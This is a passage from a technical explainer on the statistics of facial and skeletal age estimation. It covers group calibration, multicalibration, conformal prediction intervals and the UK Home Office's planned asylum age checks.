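The direct fix is to measure how estimates vary at each age within each group, then use that group's likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Forensic doctors already do this for sex. The tooth and knee models described earlier have separate curves for males and females, who mature at different ages.

Calibrating by region as well requires a large test. Showing a rate below 1% takes at least 300 people per group at each age, so testing twelve groups at each age from 13 to 17 would require 18,000 minors, all photographed under the service's own conditions. The operator also needs to know the age mix within each group, which few operators can measure even for the whole site.

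To calibrate by group, the service has to know which group a visitor belongs to. An immigration authority has a recorded sex and a claimed nationality. A website usually has neither, and asking invites false answers, because an adult could avoid a check by naming the group with the lower threshold. Software could guess the group from the face. If it put a visitor with an estimate of 21 in the older-looking group with 80% probability, the probability of being a minor would be 9.2%, between the two groups' figures. But the service would then be classifying its customers by ethnicity to check their age, and the classifier would make its own errors.

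POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, notes that the Equality Act 2010 may apply if age estimation works less well for some groups. The Act also restricts correcting for this by treating ethnic groups differently. A neutral rule that disadvantages one ethnic group can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Treating a person less favourably because of their race generally can't be justified in this way, although the Act has exceptions, including some for immigration. Recording someone's ethnic origin also raises a difficulty under data protection law, because it is special-category data. POST explains that age estimation itself generally doesn't count as processing special-category biometric data, because it doesn't identify anybody.

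One argument for group-specific thresholds is that a single threshold already treats people differently, because the software reacts to their faces whether or not anyone records their group. Correcting for this is like correcting a thermometer that reads too high. The statistical argument is persuasive, but an adult sent for a document check because of a group-specific threshold has still been singled out by origin. It is safer to use group data to test the software, but not to make decisions about individuals. For example, a tester could recruit volunteers who state their background, find that a product overestimates the ages of West African girls, and ask the developer to collect more photographs. According to a British government study cited by POST, the main barrier to fairer estimators is a lack of high-quality, representative data, which the market alone is unlikely to fix.

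### Multicalibration

Correcting the probabilities for twelve groups can still leave errors in a smaller group, such as West African girls with glasses. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three co-authors proposed multicalibration, which requires probabilities to be approximately calibrated within every group in a long list, even if the groups overlap.

The method starts with any set of predicted probabilities and a sample of people of known age. The developer searches for a group and a probability level at which the average prediction is wrong by more than a tolerance α. For example, a group of older-looking people might all have been given a 6.6% probability of being minors when 11% of them are. The developer shifts those predictions by the average gap Δ and searches again.

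This process must end because each correction lowers the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities), which can't fall below zero. Correcting the probabilities for a share *m* of the sample lowers the score by *m*Δ², so if the developer ignores groups smaller than *m*, at most 1/(*m*α²) corrections are possible. In the example, correcting the older-looking visitors with an estimate of 21 would improve the site's score by only about 0.00003, so a developer who watched only the overall score would not notice the problem.

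Multicalibration requires an input that distinguishes the groups. If the only input is an estimate of 21, every visitor with that estimate gets the same probability, even if the correct figure is 2.4% for one group and 11% for another. A network that takes the whole photograph as input can give these visitors different probabilities without anyone asking for or recording their ethnicity. It may do so by inferring ethnicity from the face, however, and the legal question remains open.

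Calibration within groups also requires a lot of data. Ten probability levels in twelve groups make 120 cells, so 300 people per cell would mean 36,000 people of known age. Levels near 1% need more people per cell. The result still depends on the sample's age mix, and by the theorems above it doesn't equalise error rates between groups with different base rates.

### Setting the threshold for the worst-affected group

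An operator can protect minors in every group without knowing anyone's group by setting a challenge age strict enough for the group with the highest FPR. The next table compares this single challenge age with group-specific ones for the two invented groups. The target is for at most 0.07% of 17-year-olds to pass, and the adults are evenly spread from 18 to 47.

| Challenge age | 17-year-olds who pass (younger-looking, older-looking) | Adults who must prove their age (younger-looking, older-looking) |
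|---|---|---|
| 25 for everyone | 0.02%, 0.26% | 28%, 22% |
| 24 for the younger-looking, 26 for the older-looking | 0.07%, 0.07% | 25%, 25% |
| 26 for everyone | under 0.01%, 0.07% | 32%, 25% |

A threshold of 26 for everyone protects the older-looking minors as well as their own threshold would. However, almost a third of the adults who look young have to prove their age. In a shop, that seems acceptable because it avoids asking customers about their ethnicity. The test described earlier, which only idemia-003 passed in the November results, was of this sort.

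Sampling error complicates the choice. The highest of twelve measured rates is probably a little too high, because it is likely to be the highest partly by chance, and a small group can have a low measured rate by chance. An operator can instead use the upper end of each group's interval. Groups with few photographs will then raise the threshold for everybody, but this gives developers a reason to collect more.

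Raising the threshold shrinks the gap between groups in percentage points but widens it as a ratio. At a threshold of 18, half of the older-looking 17-year-olds and 21% of the younger-looking ones would pass, a ratio of 2.4. At 25, the ratio is 16. A critic who cites the higher ratio and a supplier who cites the fall in both rates would both be correct. The number of children wrongly classified falls in both groups, which seems more important than the ratio as long as the strict threshold only delays adults.

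### The British plan for disputed asylum ages

The UK Home Office plans to use facial age estimation in asylum cases, on a population that includes the groups with the largest errors. In these cases, a strict threshold takes extra time and may also place an adult among children.

According to the Home Office guide *Facial age estimation* (29 May 2026), when someone arrives without documents and claims to be a child, immigration officers treat them as an adult only if two officers independently find that their appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18. Officers treat anyone else whose age remains in doubt as a child and refer them to a local authority for a fuller assessment. The software's estimate would give the officers additional information.

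The Home Office awarded the contract the day before. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* reports that it is worth £322,000 over three years, with Akhter Computers as the main contractor and Cognitec supplying the biometrics. The Home Office is testing the software during 2026 and intends to introduce it at the border in 2027. *Home Office awards contract, plans 2027 implementation for using AI*, from the immigration-law news service EIN, mentions a trial on live cases at a processing centre in Dover.

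Three weeks later the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of a leaked internal Home Office evaluation from April 2025. The Home Office had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mainly visa and residence-permit photographs, and the evaluation mostly discusses the "best performing supplier". On average, that supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. Its average error for Sub-Saharan African males was double that of other groups, and for Sub-Saharan African girls under 18 it was 4.6 years. Lighthouse Reports could not establish whether the supplier was Cognitec, so the 4.6-year figure may not describe Cognitec's software.

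The average error of 4.6 years doesn't show how many girls the software would take for adults. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the girl's age, about a quarter of those who had just turned 14 would get an estimate of 18 or more, and 8% of those who had just turned 17 would get 25 or more. If the software instead made every girl look exactly 4.6 years older, all the 14-year-olds would get estimates above 18, but none of the 17-year-olds would reach 25. The Home Office could use likelihoods for that group to correct a constant offset but not random scatter, and the published figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

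Lighthouse Reports used NIST's results for an algorithm that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The software estimated that more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds in the border photographs were over 18, and more than a third in the better immigration-office photographs. Across all of NIST's collections, it made this error for more than half of 16-year-olds born in West Africa and fewer than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe. With a challenge age of 24, far fewer 16-year-olds were counted as adults, but the error was more than ten times as likely for those born in West Africa as for those born in Eastern Europe. Among asylum seekers whose ages were disputed in 2025, the largest group came from Sub-Saharan Africa, and less than 2% were European.

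These rates don't predict the share of children whom officers would treat as adults, because a cut-off at 18 leaves no margin, while the officers' test is "significantly over 18". The guide says that the software can allow a similar margin but doesn't specify its size, which will largely determine how many children the software classifies as adults.

### The critics and the replies

Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) argues that the government should scrap the plans, citing the worse results for Africans. Anna Bacciarelli, a researcher at the organisation, told the investigators that officers tend to trust a computer over their own judgement. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the Home Office's age-estimation committee until it closed, said its members "would have been quite damning" about the software. According to Lighthouse Reports'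 *Asylum by Algorithm*, the committee closed days before ministers announced the plan.

Others doubt that any existing test covers the right people. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, argues that hunger, illness, trauma and a dangerous journey can change how a young person looks, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*. The leaked evaluation partly supports this. It included around 500 people photographed when they first encountered officials, and those pictures were routinely worse than later ones of the same people. The evaluators could not tell whether poor health or poor photographs caused the bad estimates.

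Visa photographs alone can't establish that age estimates are calibrated for everyone in a demographic group. A teenager who sat for a portrait in Nairobi and one who has just crossed the Channel in a small boat may both be classed as Sub-Saharan African, but likelihoods measured on people like the first could give an age that is wrong by years for the second.

The Home Office's main answer is that the tool only assists officers, who will make every decision. It told Lighthouse Reports that when officers are uncertain, they will always treat people as children until a further assessment. The National Physical Laboratory is to review the testing independently. The guide acknowledges that performance can vary with ethnicity, skin tone, gender and place of birth. It says that suppliers take the problem seriously and that the Home Office has tested algorithms across ethnicities and genders. It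 gives an error of around 2.5 years for the best systems near age 18, but doesn't break this down by group.

Keeping a human in charge limits the damage from a single bad estimate but doesn't make the estimate calibrated. An officer who sees "22" for a boy from Nigeria and "22" for a boy from Albania will presumably give the two numbers the same weight unless told that they mean different things, and telling the officer this would bring back the legal problem of treating people differently by origin.

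Cognitec said it was not allowed to discuss the project. In a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*, it said that demographic differences occur in every algorithm NIST has tested, often because of image quality, and that its own bias is low "compared to other algorithms of similar overall accuracy". The company says it is working on its training objective and more diverse data.

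NIST's August 2025 tables partly support the claim of low bias for the version of Cognitec's software they cover. Nine other algorithms had an MAE close to Cognitec's 2.5 years at ages 18 to 24 on the immigration-office photographs. In a comparison of 17-year-old men from six regions, Cognitec's Gini coefficient is lower than those of seven of the nine. In a comparison of both sexes from East Africa, East Asia and Eastern Europe, it is higher than those of six. At a challenge age of 25, the software passed 8% (± 3) of the East African women and 0.6% (± 0.6) of the East African men.

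Supporters can also point out that officers already make many mistakes without software. POST reports that 17% of the people initially judged to be adults between July and December 2025 were later found to be children. (Biometric Update reverses this figure, presenting it as the share of people wrongly taken for children.) *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) cites an inspection in which local authorities had later decided the cases of 29 people treated as adults and found that 22 were children. This share is much higher, probably because the 29 were not typical of everyone judged to be an adult. Software with known error rates could reduce these mistakes, but only a trial that reports officers' mistakes with and without it, for each demographic group, would show whether it does.

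When software causes such mistakes, correcting them one at a time doesn't expose the bias behind them. Jha explains that a young person can challenge the first decision only through judicial review, and that the Supreme Court upheld the Home Office's policy in 2021 on the ground that challenges to individual decisions should deal with individual errors. A lawyer may be able to prove that one girl is 16, but only a test on many people of known age can show that the software adds several years to most girls from her region. The Home Office's first-encounter photographs covered about 500 people of all ages and origins, probably too few to test the software on 17-year-olds from any one group.

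## Conformal prediction intervals for age and what their coverage promises

A developer who has tested an estimator on people of known age can use the errors to attach an interval to every new estimate, such as 16 to 24 for an estimate of 20. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for setting the width of these intervals so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the person's chronological age. This share is called the coverage. The methods don't assume that the errors follow a bell curve, and they reach the chosen coverage even when the estimator is inaccurate. The coverage applies to a group of people, not to the one person an age check has to decide about.

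### Building an interval from known errors

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Han, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Split Localized Conformal Prediction*, use as their starting point. It has four steps:

1. Take *n* people of known age whose photographs the developer did not use for training. They form the calibration set.
2. Run the software on each photograph and calculate a score, the absolute error |*â* − *a*|.
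3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of misses the operator accepts. Call this score *d*.
4. Give every new person the interval from *â* − *d* to *â* + *d*.

With 999 people and α at 10%, the rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so *d* is the 900th smallest error. For the estimator in the earlier worked example, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 years, *d* would be about 4.1 years. A visitor with an estimate of 20 would get an interval from 15.9 to 24.1.

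The guarantee comes from ranking the new visitor together with the 999 people in the calibration set by the size of their errors. If nothing distinguishes the visitor from the others, the visitor is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so there is a 90% probability that the visitor's error is among the 900 smallest. When it is, the error is at most *d* and the interval contains the visitor's age.

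This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the people would not change the probabilities, so the new visitor could just as well have been in the calibration set. A random sample of a service's own users, photographed by the service's own process, comes close to meeting this assumption. It fails for volunteers photographed in a studio and for several photographs of the same person.

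The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A single set of 999 people usually gives intervals that cover between 88% and 92% of users. With 99 people, the range is roughly 83% to 95%.

Exchangeability is the only assumption, so the guarantee holds however inaccurate the software is. Suppose a program returned 30 for every visitor to the earlier site, where a tenth of visitors are aged 13 to 17 and the rest 18 to 47. Split conformal prediction would give everyone an interval from 15 to 45, which covers exactly 90% of them. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) therefore evaluates intervals by their average width as well as their coverage.

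### Letting the width vary

In the simplest version, everyone gets an interval of the same width, whether their photograph is sharp or dim. Conformalised quantile regression removes this restriction. The developer trains a network to return two ages for each photograph, a lower one that only 5% of people with that look are younger than, and an upper one that only 5% are older than. These predictions may be wrong, so the developer corrects them on the calibration set with the score

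max(lower − *a*, *a* − upper)

The score is positive if the person's age is outside the predicted range and negative if it is inside. The developer takes the score at the same rank as before and moves both ends of each predicted range outward by that amount, or inward if the score is negative. For example, if the network predicts 17 to 23 for a sharp photograph and 14 to 27 for a dim one, and the score at that rank is 1.2 years, the intervals become 15.8 to 24.2 and 12.8 to 28.2.

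Sesia and Romano (2021), in *Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms*, look for the shortest interval that reaches the target coverage. On artificial data with skewed errors, their intervals had an average length of 3.2, compared with 5.2 for conformalised quantile regression at the same 90% coverage. Their intervals were shorter because they cut off only one end of the distribution instead of both.

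For a legal age, however, the shortest interval can be the wrong one. If it is short because it leaves out the youngest 10% of people with a certain look, everyone it misses is younger than its lower end. An operator who needs to keep minors out can calibrate the lower end separately, by ranking the signed error *â* − *a* instead of its absolute value. Han and colleagues describe this variant, which allows a different α for each end. With α at 5% for the lower end and no upper end, the estimator in the example would again need a margin of about 4.1 years.

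### How 90% coverage can fail every minor

Coverage is an average over everyone the service checks, so a developer could truthfully advertise 90% coverage even if the intervals miss every minor's true age. Suppose the service checks 1,000 people, 50 of whom are minors. If the intervals miss the true ages of all 50 minors and 50 of the 950 adults, they still contain the true ages of the other 900 people, or 90%.

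A milder version of this is likely in practice. The earlier network trained mostly on adults estimates 17-year-olds at 19.6 on average. On the site with 10% minors, its intervals need a margin of 4.6 years on each side for 90% coverage. Those intervals contain the right age for 91% of adults but only 79% of minors. Nearly all the misses among minors are overestimates, and about 7% of 17-year-olds get an interval entirely above 18.

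Conformal prediction guarantees the share of people whose intervals contain their true age, but it doesn't identify the people whose intervals are wrong. In *From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability*, Ernsting, Winter and colleagues (2023) used conformalised quantile regression to estimate age from brain scans, with 1,000 people in the calibration set. They write that the guarantees hold "for every participant", which is easy to read as a guarantee about each individual.

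No method can close this gap completely. Han and colleagues cite proofs that, without any assumption about the errors, intervals with guaranteed coverage for every possible photograph would have to be infinitely long on average. This is because each face is practically unique, so no calibration set contains enough people who look exactly like the new visitor to show how the software errs on them.

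### A lower bound above 18

The probability that a person is an adult depends on the share of minors among a site's visitors, so a 95% interval with a lower end of 18 does not mean that the person is an adult with 95% probability. In the example, the estimator's errors are distributed the same way at every age, so a margin of 4.1 years gives 95% coverage on any site, and a visitor with an estimate of 22.1 always has a lower bound of 18.0. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that this visitor is a minor is 0.4% on a site with 2% minors, 2.2% on one with 10% and 12% on one with 40%.

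The intervals are equally valid on all three sites, because 95% of each site's users are at least as old as their lower bound. But only a small share of users have a lower bound of 18, and the proportion of minors among them still depends on the site's base rate.

### Calibrating on minors only

A developer can also apply a conformal guarantee to the share of minors who pass. For this, the calibration set contains only minors, and the score is the age estimate. With the estimates ranked from lowest to highest, the cut-off is the one at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A visitor passes only if their estimate is above the cut-off. If a new minor is exchangeable with those in the calibration set, the probability that they pass is at most α.

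This doesn't require a base rate, an error curve or any adults, but for α = 1% it does require at least 99 minors. With 99, the rank is 100 × 0.99 = 99, so the cut-off is the highest estimate in the set. With 98, the rank is still 99, but there is no 99th estimate, so the only safe rule is to challenge everyone. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) points out that, in general, the smallest error rate that can be guaranteed with *n* people is 1/(*n* + 1).

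The same rule can produce a number for each visitor, called a conformal p-value:

*p* = (1 + the number of calibration minors with an estimate at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If 4 of 999 minors have an estimate at least as high as the visitor's, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the visitor passes at α = 1%. The 0.5% measures how unusual such an estimate would be for a minor, not the probability that the visitor is a minor. Readers could easily confuse the two if a report printed the figure without explanation.

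The 1% guarantee from 99 minors holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and the operator has only one set. The cut-off from a particular set has a 37% chance of letting through more than 1% of the service's minors, and a 5% chance of letting through more than 3%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 minors, the same number as for a test in which no minor passes. With 999 minors, the average guarantee allows 9 to be above the cut-off, but the 95% guarantee allows only 4.

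Small sets also produce erratic cut-offs. If the software estimates that one of the 99 minors is 38, perhaps because of a shadow across the face, every adult with an estimate of 38 or less has to prove their age. The guarantee for minors does not limit how many adults this affects.

The result holds only for minors with the same mix of ages as the calibration set. For regula-000, calibrating on a large set with equal numbers of minors aged 14, 15, 16 and 17 would give a 1% cut-off of about 25, at which 2.4% of 17-year-olds would pass. The developer can avoid this by calibrating on 17-year-olds alone, which would raise the cut-off to about 26. Since younger minors pass less often, that cut-off should be strict enough for any mix of minors.

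The coverage guarantee can also fail if the minors who try to enter a site look older than those in the calibration set or make several attempts.

### A test on collarbone scans

Venema, De Luca and colleagues (2026), in *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation*, applied split conformal prediction to forensic age estimation. They trained software to estimate age from computed tomography (CT) scans of the inner end of the collarbone, next to the breastbone. Doctors often look at this part of the bone when assessing whether a young person is an adult, because it is one of the last parts of the skeleton to mature.

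The study used full-body scans of 1,158 people from the New Mexico Decedent Image Database who died between the ages of 14 and 25. Their average age was 21.3, and 73% were male. The training set had 742 scans, the validation set 184 and the test set 232, with a similar age distribution in each.

The software first separates bone from soft tissue and identifies the collarbones by their shape. It then cuts out a 2.5-centimetre cube around the inner end of each. A first network estimates age from five evenly spaced slices of the cube, and the researchers calculate how much each slice contributes to the estimate to locate the most informative position. A second network then estimates age from two horizontal and two vertical slices at or near that position. The final result is the average of the estimates for the left and right collarbones.

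On the test scans, the MAE was 1.55 years, with a margin of 0.16. Human experts had errors of about 1.9 years in earlier studies, but those studies tested different people with a wider range of ages. A network that processed the whole cube in three dimensions had errors 0.46 years larger on average than the new software on the same test scans. Like the face estimators, the software tended to overestimate the ages of the youngest people and underestimate those of the oldest.

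To build the intervals, Venema and colleagues ranked the absolute errors on the 184 validation scans. They then followed European forensic guidelines, which recommend using the "minimum age", the lower end of the interval. The examiner treats the person as an adult only if the minimum age is at least 18. If the software estimates 20.5 and the margin is 2.09 years, the minimum age is 18.4 and the person counts as an adult. With a margin of 2.97 years, the same person counts as a minor.

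The test scans included 38 minors and 194 adults. The table shows the result at each coverage level, with the numbers of minors worked out from the published percentages.

| Intended coverage | Margin | Estimate needed | Minors counted as adults | Adults counted as adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interval | 0 | 18.0 | 28 of 38 | 96% |
| 60% | 1.44 years | 19.4 | 7 of 38 | 82% |
| 80% | 2.09 years | 20.1 | 3 of 38 | 72% |
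| 90% | 2.97 years | 21.0 | 1 of 38 | 62% |
| 95% | 3.72 years | 21.7 | 0 of 38 | 52% |
| 99% | 5.60 years | 23.6 | 0 of 38 | 15% |

Without a margin (first row), the software classified almost three-quarters of the minors as adults, even though its MAE was only 1.55 years. The margin greatly reduces this error, but at 95% coverage nearly half of the adults count as minors.

The dataset has only 38 minors, too few to support Venema and colleagues' conclusion that coverage above 95% has no practical advantage in it because the software already identifies every minor. Even if none of the 38 pass, the true share of minors who pass could still be as high as 8%. At 90% coverage, where one minor passed, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 0.1% to 14%.

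The intervals are probably also too narrow. The researchers chose between models using the same validation scans that they later used to set the margins, so the errors on those scans are likely to be smaller than on new ones. The MAE was 1.34 years on the validation scans and 1.55 on the test scans. If all errors grow in that proportion, the 90% intervals would cover only about 85% to 87% of new people. The coverage on the test scans would show whether the intervals are too narrow, but Venema and colleagues don't report it. They also leave out the "+ 1" in the rank, but with 184 scans this changes the margin very little.

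Calibrating on minors only would have been impractical with these data. About 16% of the people were minors, so the validation set had roughly 30. With 30 minors, the lowest pass rate that calibration can guarantee is 1/31, or 3.2%.

The paper's table also gives the share of actual adults among the people the software classifies as adults. At 80% coverage, this share is 98% (the caption gives 96%, but 98% matches the counts). It is this high partly because only a small share of the people tested were minors. If half were minors and the error rates stayed the same, it would be 90%.

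The coverage of separate intervals doesn't carry over to the combined result when doctors examine several parts of the body, because under the guidelines they should use the highest of the minimum ages. If each of three examinations has a 5% chance of giving a minimum age that is too high, the highest could be too high in up to 15% of cases.

Venema and colleagues acknowledge that scans of living people differ from post-mortem scans, for example in body position and movement, and that they need to test the software on living people before anyone uses it in real cases. But the company Panacea Cooperative Research is already adding it to its commercial forensic software. Two of the researchers sit on the company's board, and all of them have a patent application with the company.

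### Results on faces

There seem to be few published tests of conformal prediction on faces, and their intervals are mostly too wide for an age check. *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that return a probability for every age. For each photograph, its method finds the shortest run of ages that includes the most probable age and whose total probability reaches a threshold chosen using a calibration set. *FlowSDR* (2026) instead predicts age from simple measurements of edges and colours, without a face network.

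Both studies used UTKFace, a public collection of more than 20,000 faces. Zhang and colleagues also used IMDB, a much larger collection of celebrity photographs, and Han and colleagues also used IMDB-WIKI, which overlaps with IMDB.

| Method | Photographs | Measured coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | UTKFace | 90.3% | 30 ages |
| Zhang and colleagues | IMDB | 90.2% | 28 ages |
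| *FlowSDR* | UTKFace | 94.5% | 37 years |
| Han and colleagues, conformalised quantile regression | IMDB-WIKI | 91.2% | 23 years |
| Han and colleagues, localised method | IMDB-WIKI | 90.0% | 4.7 years |

With a symmetrical interval 30 years wide, a visitor would need an estimate of 33 for the lower end to reach 18. These widths probably depend more on the networks and photographs than on conformal prediction. If regula-000's errors at ages 18 to 24 followed a bell curve, its 90% interval would be about 9 years wide.

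The 4.7-year interval in the last row is hard to believe because it implies an MAE of about 1.1 years, half that of the best algorithm in NIST's November results, and on less uniform photographs. IMDB-WIKI contains many pictures of the same celebrities, so a random split would put the same people into both the training and the test set, which might explain part of the result. The interval also widens to 8.5 years when the software compares each new face with 10% of the training photographs instead of 30%.

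Han and colleagues report coverage by age. Their localised method covered 90.0% of people aged 0 to 20, 90.2% of those aged 21 to 60 and 89.8% of older people. These figures suggest that coverage doesn't differ much between the age bands, but the youngest band combines toddlers with 20-year-olds, so we can't tell from it what the coverage is at 17. They don't give coverage by sex or ethnicity for faces, and Zhang and colleagues give no breakdown by age or group. Given how much pass rates differ between groups in NIST's tests, an overall figure of 90% is weak evidence of the coverage for 17-year-old girls from West Africa.

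### Different cameras and different people

The coverage guarantee still holds when a model is used on people unlike those it was trained on, provided the calibration set matches the people it is used on. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues showed this on UTKFace by training a model on people aged 18 to 50, then calibrating and testing it on people over 50. The model's estimates were far off, but the intervals widened enough to keep their coverage. With 50 people in the calibration set, they were about two and a half times as wide as for people in the training range.

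Much of that width came from a constant offset, which can be estimated from the calibration set. When the researchers subtracted the average calibration error before ranking the remaining errors, the intervals for people over 50 became slightly narrower than the original intervals for people aged 18 to 50. Their own method uses the data to set how much of the average error to subtract, because an average from only five or ten people is unreliable.

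A mismatch between calibration and use is much more serious, because the intervals don't widen to compensate. Suppose a developer calibrates the estimator from the worked example on a large number of 17-year-olds, for a pass rate of 1%, which gives a cut-off of 22.8. If the service's cameras make everyone look a year older, 2.7% of 17-year-olds pass. If poor light raises the standard deviation of the errors from 2.5 years to 3.5, 4.8% pass. The operator would still have a certificate for a 1% pass rate. Likewise, if the Home Office calibrated a margin on visa photographs, it would have no guarantee for asylum seekers photographed on arrival.

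### Partial remedies

If the mix of people is all that has changed, weights can restore the guarantee. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Ryan Tibshirani and others in 2019, that weights each person in the calibration set by the share of such people in the new population divided by their share in the calibration set. Weights can also correct for a different mix of ages among minors. If a calibration set has equal numbers at each age from 14 to 17, but 64% of a site's minors are 17, each 17-year-old counts as 2.56 people (64% divided by 25%) and the cut-off rises.

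The operator has to know the site's age mix to set the weights. Weighting by age, like replacing the training prior, can't help if people of the same age look different on the new cameras. When a few people carry most of the weight, the cut-off depends on those few faces.

Localised methods adjust the interval to each photograph. The version by Han and colleagues finds training photographs that the network represents similarly to the new one, giving more weight to closer matches. It uses the network's errors on those photographs to set a provisional margin, then corrects all the margins using the calibration set. A dim photograph gets a wide interval if the network tends to make large errors on similar dim photographs. Coverage is still guaranteed only on average over all users. Han and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target for each kind of photograph as the data grow without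 limit, but this gives little assurance for a rare group with few photographs.

Other methods adjust the margins continually as the population changes, according to Ashouritaklimi and colleagues. These require checking afterwards whether each interval contained the person's true age, which a service can't do for people who pass without showing a document.

A more direct remedy is to calibrate separately within each group. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) did this for predictions of how brain volumes change over time. It grouped people in five different ways, by demographic or medical characteristics, and reached 90% coverage in every subgroup.

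Separate calibration requires more people of known age. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested methods for overlapping groups, using online comments that mention characteristics such as religion or gender. Its own method came closest to the target coverage within groups once the calibration set had more than 500 comments per group on average. A simpler method did best with 250 per group but did not improve with more data.

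Calibrating an age check with a 1% guarantee for each of twelve groups would take at least 1,188 minors, or about 3,600 to be 95% sure of the rate in any given group. If the operator then applied the highest of the twelve cut-offs to everyone, minors in each group would have at most a 1% chance of passing on average. The guarantee would still not cover a group the developer left out of the calibration.

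## Combining a face estimate with other evidence of age

An operator often has evidence of a visitor's age besides the face scan. Many services ask for a date of birth, and some can also see how a person uses their account. Bayes' rule can combine all of this evidence into one probability that the visitor is under the legal age, provided the operator knows how much the pieces of evidence overlap.

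### Multiplying likelihood ratios

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of being a minor by its likelihood ratio. The result then serves as the prior odds for the next piece:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the face × ratio for the birth date × ratio for the behaviour

In the earlier worked example, one visitor in ten to the site is a minor. Suppose a visitor to that site gets an estimate of 20. The visitor has declared an adult date of birth, as 40% of minors and 99% of adults do. Software that monitors behaviour has also flagged the account, as it does for 60% of minors and 10% of adults. All these rates are invented.

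| Evidence | Minors | Adults | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being under 18 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base rate) | | | | 10% |
| Face estimate of 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Adult date of birth | 40% | 99% | 0.40 | 4.7% |
| Behavioural flag | 60% | 10% | 6 | 23% |

Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the three factors gives 1/9 × 1.1 × 0.40 × 6, or about 0.3, which is a probability of 23%. The order of multiplication makes no difference.

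The declared birth date is weak evidence of adulthood because so many minors give a false one. A declared age below the limit would be far stronger evidence that the person is a minor. Here 60% of minors and 1% of adults declare an age below the limit, so the likelihood ratio is 60. Combined with the face estimate, that would put the probability that the person is a minor at 88%.

The absence of a flag is also evidence. Since 40% of minors and 90% of adults are not flagged, the ratio is 0.44, which would have lowered the probability from 4.7% to 2.2%. For an account too new to have any behaviour to examine, the ratio is instead 1 if minors and adults are equally likely to have new accounts, and above 1 if minors are more likely to.

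### Multiplying at each year of age

The 23% is correct only if the three pieces of evidence are independent among minors and among adults. They probably aren't, because all three depend on age within each group. A 17-year-old is more likely than a 13-year-old to look 20 and probably more likely to claim to be an adult. A 19-year-old may behave more like a 17-year-old than like a 45-year-old.

The safer method is to multiply the likelihoods separately for each age and add up at the end:

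P(*a* given all the evidence) ∝ P(*a*) × P(face given *a*) × P(birth date given *a*) × P(behaviour given *a*)

The next table does this with rates that vary by age but have the same averages as before. The second column, taken from the earlier worked example, shows how many of 100,000 visitors have an estimated age of 20.

| Age | Estimated at 20 | Declare an adult date | Flagged | Visitors with all three |
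|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 20% | 75% | 1 |
| 14 | 18 | 30% | 70% | 4 |
| 15 | 43 | 40% | 60% | 10 |
| 16 | 89 | 50% | 50% | 22 |
| 17 | 155 | 60% | 45% | 42 |
| **All minors** | **311** | | | **79** |
| 18 to 20 | 1,268 | 99% | 35% | 439 |
| 21 to 24 | 1,156 | 99% | 20% | 229 |
| 25 to 47 | 105 | 99% | 5% | 5 |
| **All adults** | **2,529** | | | **673** |

The probability of being a minor is 79/752, or 10.5%, less than half of the 23% from the shortcut. Most of the difference comes from the flag. The software flags only 10% of all adults on the site, but it flags 27% of adults with an estimate of 20, because nearly all of them are under 25. The minors with that estimate are mostly 16 or 17, and the software flags about half of them. For visitors who look 20, the flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 instead of 6. For an estimate of 16, the shortcut gives 79% and the calculation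 by age gives 53%.

This method needs test results for every signal at each year of age, from people whose ages the operator has confirmed. Using declared ages instead would make the signals look weaker than they are. On this site, 4.3% of the people who declare an adult date of birth are minors, so a tester who treated the whole group as adults would measure a flag rate of 12% for adults instead of 10%.

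Signals can also depend on each other among people of the same age. A 15-year-old who lies about their birth date may also take care not to mention school. If the software flagged 70% of the minors who give their real age but only 45% of those who claim to be adults, the average would still be 60%, but the ratio for someone who has declared an adult birth date would be 4.5, and the first calculation would give 18% instead of 23%.

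One remedy is to train a single model on all the signals together, so that it learns from the data how they overlap. The model's probabilities will still reflect the share of minors in its training data, which is a weakness of any classifier.

### Two photographs of the same face

A second photograph looks like an easy way to get more evidence, but it has most of the same error as the first. A person who looks old for their age looks old in both. If the errors in any two photographs of the same person have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimates has a standard deviation of

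σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*)

If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, using two photographs narrows the spread by only 5%, and adding more can't bring the total reduction above 11%. If the errors were independent, two photographs would narrow it by 29%.

An operator might mistakenly multiply the two likelihoods as if the photographs were separate evidence. The table shows the effect of this mistake on the site with 10% minors when σ is 2.5 years and the average estimate is 22.

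| Photographs | Probability of being under 18, correlation of 0.8 | Probability of being under 18, if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
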